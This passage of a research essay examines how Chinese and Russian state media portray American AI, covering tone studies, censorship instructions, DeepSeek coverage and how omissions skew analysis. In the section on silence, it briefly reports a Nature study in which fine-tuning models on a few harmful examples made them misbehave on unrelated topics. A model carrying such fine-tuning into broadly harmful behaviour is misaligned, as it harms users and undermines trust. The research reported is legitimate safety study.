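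The four statements barely mention the economy. A slump lasts for months, so it can't explain why two of the statements appeared within two days of Amodei's essay, but it might explain why the replies were harsher than usual. Fravel argues that trouble at home makes Chinese leaders react more strongly to foreign provocation, so the best test would compare replies to similar provocations when the economy is strong and when it is weak.

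In February 2025 Vice President Vance warned other countries that working with authoritarian regimes on AI meant tying themselves to a master who wanted to seize their information infrastructure. According to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*, China's foreign ministry answered that it opposed drawing lines by ideology and politicising trade and technology. Its reply to Amodei in 2026 was sharper, although he had less power than Vance. Beijing may have become more sensitive to criticism by then, or it may have found it easier to rebuke a businessman than a vice president.

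Measuring domestic pressure in China is also hard because officials discourage gloomy talk about the economy. Cowhig, who translated the opening of Chen Yixin's article in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), had earlier translated a 2024 warning from Chen's ministry against disparaging the economy. Share prices, which the Brookings commentary used, are harder to censor than newspaper commentary.

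### What researchers have counted

Most studies of Chinese news about AI measure its tone. A 2024 study by Van Noort, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that state-aligned media stressed national pride and optimism and hardly ever mentioned risks. Not all Chinese journalism follows this pattern. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* reports that Chinese outlets have published dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work.

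*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) uses language models to label the tone and moral message of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language newspapers in four regions. It finds that North American newspapers lean towards cautionary stories. For China it uses the official *China Daily* and the privately owned *South China Morning Post* in Hong Kong. The *Post* supplied 986 of the 1,686 Chinese articles, or 58 percent, so the Chinese average mostly reflects that paper rather than official media.

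*A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) also compared the *Post* with the *Washington Post*. The American paper was more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong one presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. A newspaper that is optimistic about AI may overstate, understate or ignore American AI, so none of these studies can show which the Chinese press does.

American media coverage of AI is much better documented. *Contending Frames*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 for language that presented AI as a competition. The researchers first read and labelled a sample of 10,000 articles to decide which language counted. There seems to be no equivalent study of *People's Daily* or the *Global Times*. The American study covers only competitive framing, so a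 researcher would still have to check each claim about capability by hand.

Military journals could be more revealing, because officers who plan for war need to know what an opponent can do. In August 2025 researchers at the Joint Staff, which plans operations for the Chinese armed forces, published an article on military AI. Colville reports in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* that they expected AI to speed up decisions and improve drones and supply lines. They also described a "trust crisis", because nobody can see how an AI system reaches its decisions, and admitted that a traditional army was slow to adopt AI.

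The article is franker about China's weaknesses than *People's Daily* usually is, but it does not assess American AI. Colville also warns that its publication may be deliberate signalling or misdirection. A proper test would compare officers' assessments of particular American systems with what the military's newspapers told the public about them in the same month. If the officers' estimates were lower, the newspapers would be exaggerating.

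### Instructions and the coverage of DeepSeek

According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, China's publicity department texts newsroom leaders shortly before they go to print, often telling them not to "hype" a subject and to follow the official press release. A formal memo follows the next day. The department used to send these memos to editors, but editors leaked too many, so it now sends them to the people who run the publication. No leaked instruction about American AI or DeepSeek seems to be public, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the government has made leaks harder.

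There is better evidence of what officials wanted people to hear about DeepSeek. Business Recorder's *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout* reports an analysis by Graphika, a New York firm that studies online networks, which found that accounts belonging to Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media spread news of the January 2025 launch and the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance. Graphika's intelligence chief said the messages cast China as surpassing the United States. DeepSeek's model was close enough behind American ones that calling it a challenge was fair, but claiming that China had overtaken the United States would have been an overstatement.

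In China, some journalists treated DeepSeek's model as an authority. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* describes an outlet that asked it about a tax investigation into a nationalist commentator, then printed the answer word for word. By the end of February, 72 local governments were adapting the model for public services. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* suggests that this official use led to closer control, citing an upgrade the company released within weeks that was more evasive on sensitive questions.

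The Chinese government also restricted the people who could best compare Chinese and American models. RNZ (2025) carried a report that officials had discouraged leading AI executives from visiting the United States and its allies. Those who went had to tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met. DeepSeek's founder declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris. NDTV relayed a report that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Foreigners therefore have few chances to ask Chinese engineers what they think of American models.

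### Why silence is hard to code

State media can also mislead by leaving things out. In January 2026 Xinhua and two other state outlets reported a study in *Nature*, which found that training a model on a small set of harmful examples could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers had tested one of OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen, and found the weakness in both. Colville found that all three reports implied the researchers had tested two American models, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

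This omission is informative because anyone can compare the reports with the study. Other omissions are much harder to interpret. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that Chen Yixin's article did not mention the American calls for a slowdown. Amodei's essay had appeared only a day before Chen's article, so Chen had probably already finished writing.

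Software that looks for gaps in news coverage can also report gaps that don't exist. *Spotting Information biases in Chinese and Western Media* (2017) matched machine-translated Chinese news with Western stories. A manual check of 200 Western stories about China with no apparent Chinese counterpart found that the software had missed a counterpart for 12 of them. Most of the rest concerned the Communist Party, politicians, the environment or foreign affairs, which the paper suggests editors may have avoided as sensitive. A newspaper's failure to cover an American AI model is even harder to interpret, because its editors may just have thought the model unimportant.

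Reduced coverage also distorts the rate of exaggeration. Suppose a newspaper publishes ten claims about American AI in a calm month, two of them exaggerated. In a month of protests, censors tell it to print less about foreign technology, and it publishes four claims, two of them exaggerated. The share of exaggerated claims has risen from 20 to 50 percent, though their number is the same. A researcher who did not know about the instruction might conclude that the protests had made the newspaper less honest.

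Researchers could avoid this by starting with events that official media could have covered, such as every major American model released in a year. They would record whether each outlet reported the model, how it described the model's abilities and what independent tests found. When an outlet cites a foreign document, they could also check what the outlet left out, as Colville did.

### Russia

The Russian record on American AI is even thinner. President Vladimir Putin's best-known remark on the subject, from September 2017, was that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but he named no country and made no claim about American systems. In November 2023 he told a conference in Moscow that Western models were biased and ignored Russian culture, and that Russia could not accept a foreign monopoly. He used this complaint about American influence to support a larger Russian AI programme.

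Russian state media also pass on Chinese claims, so counting their reports as Russian claims would count some Chinese claims twice. The Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported Guo's remarks on the day he made them. Three days later, Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) repeated the *Global Times* criticism in English.

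Studies of Russian state television have focused on the economy, Ukraine and protests. They give reason to expect hostile coverage of American AI, but researchers would need transcripts to learn whether presenters describe it as dangerous, overrated or both.
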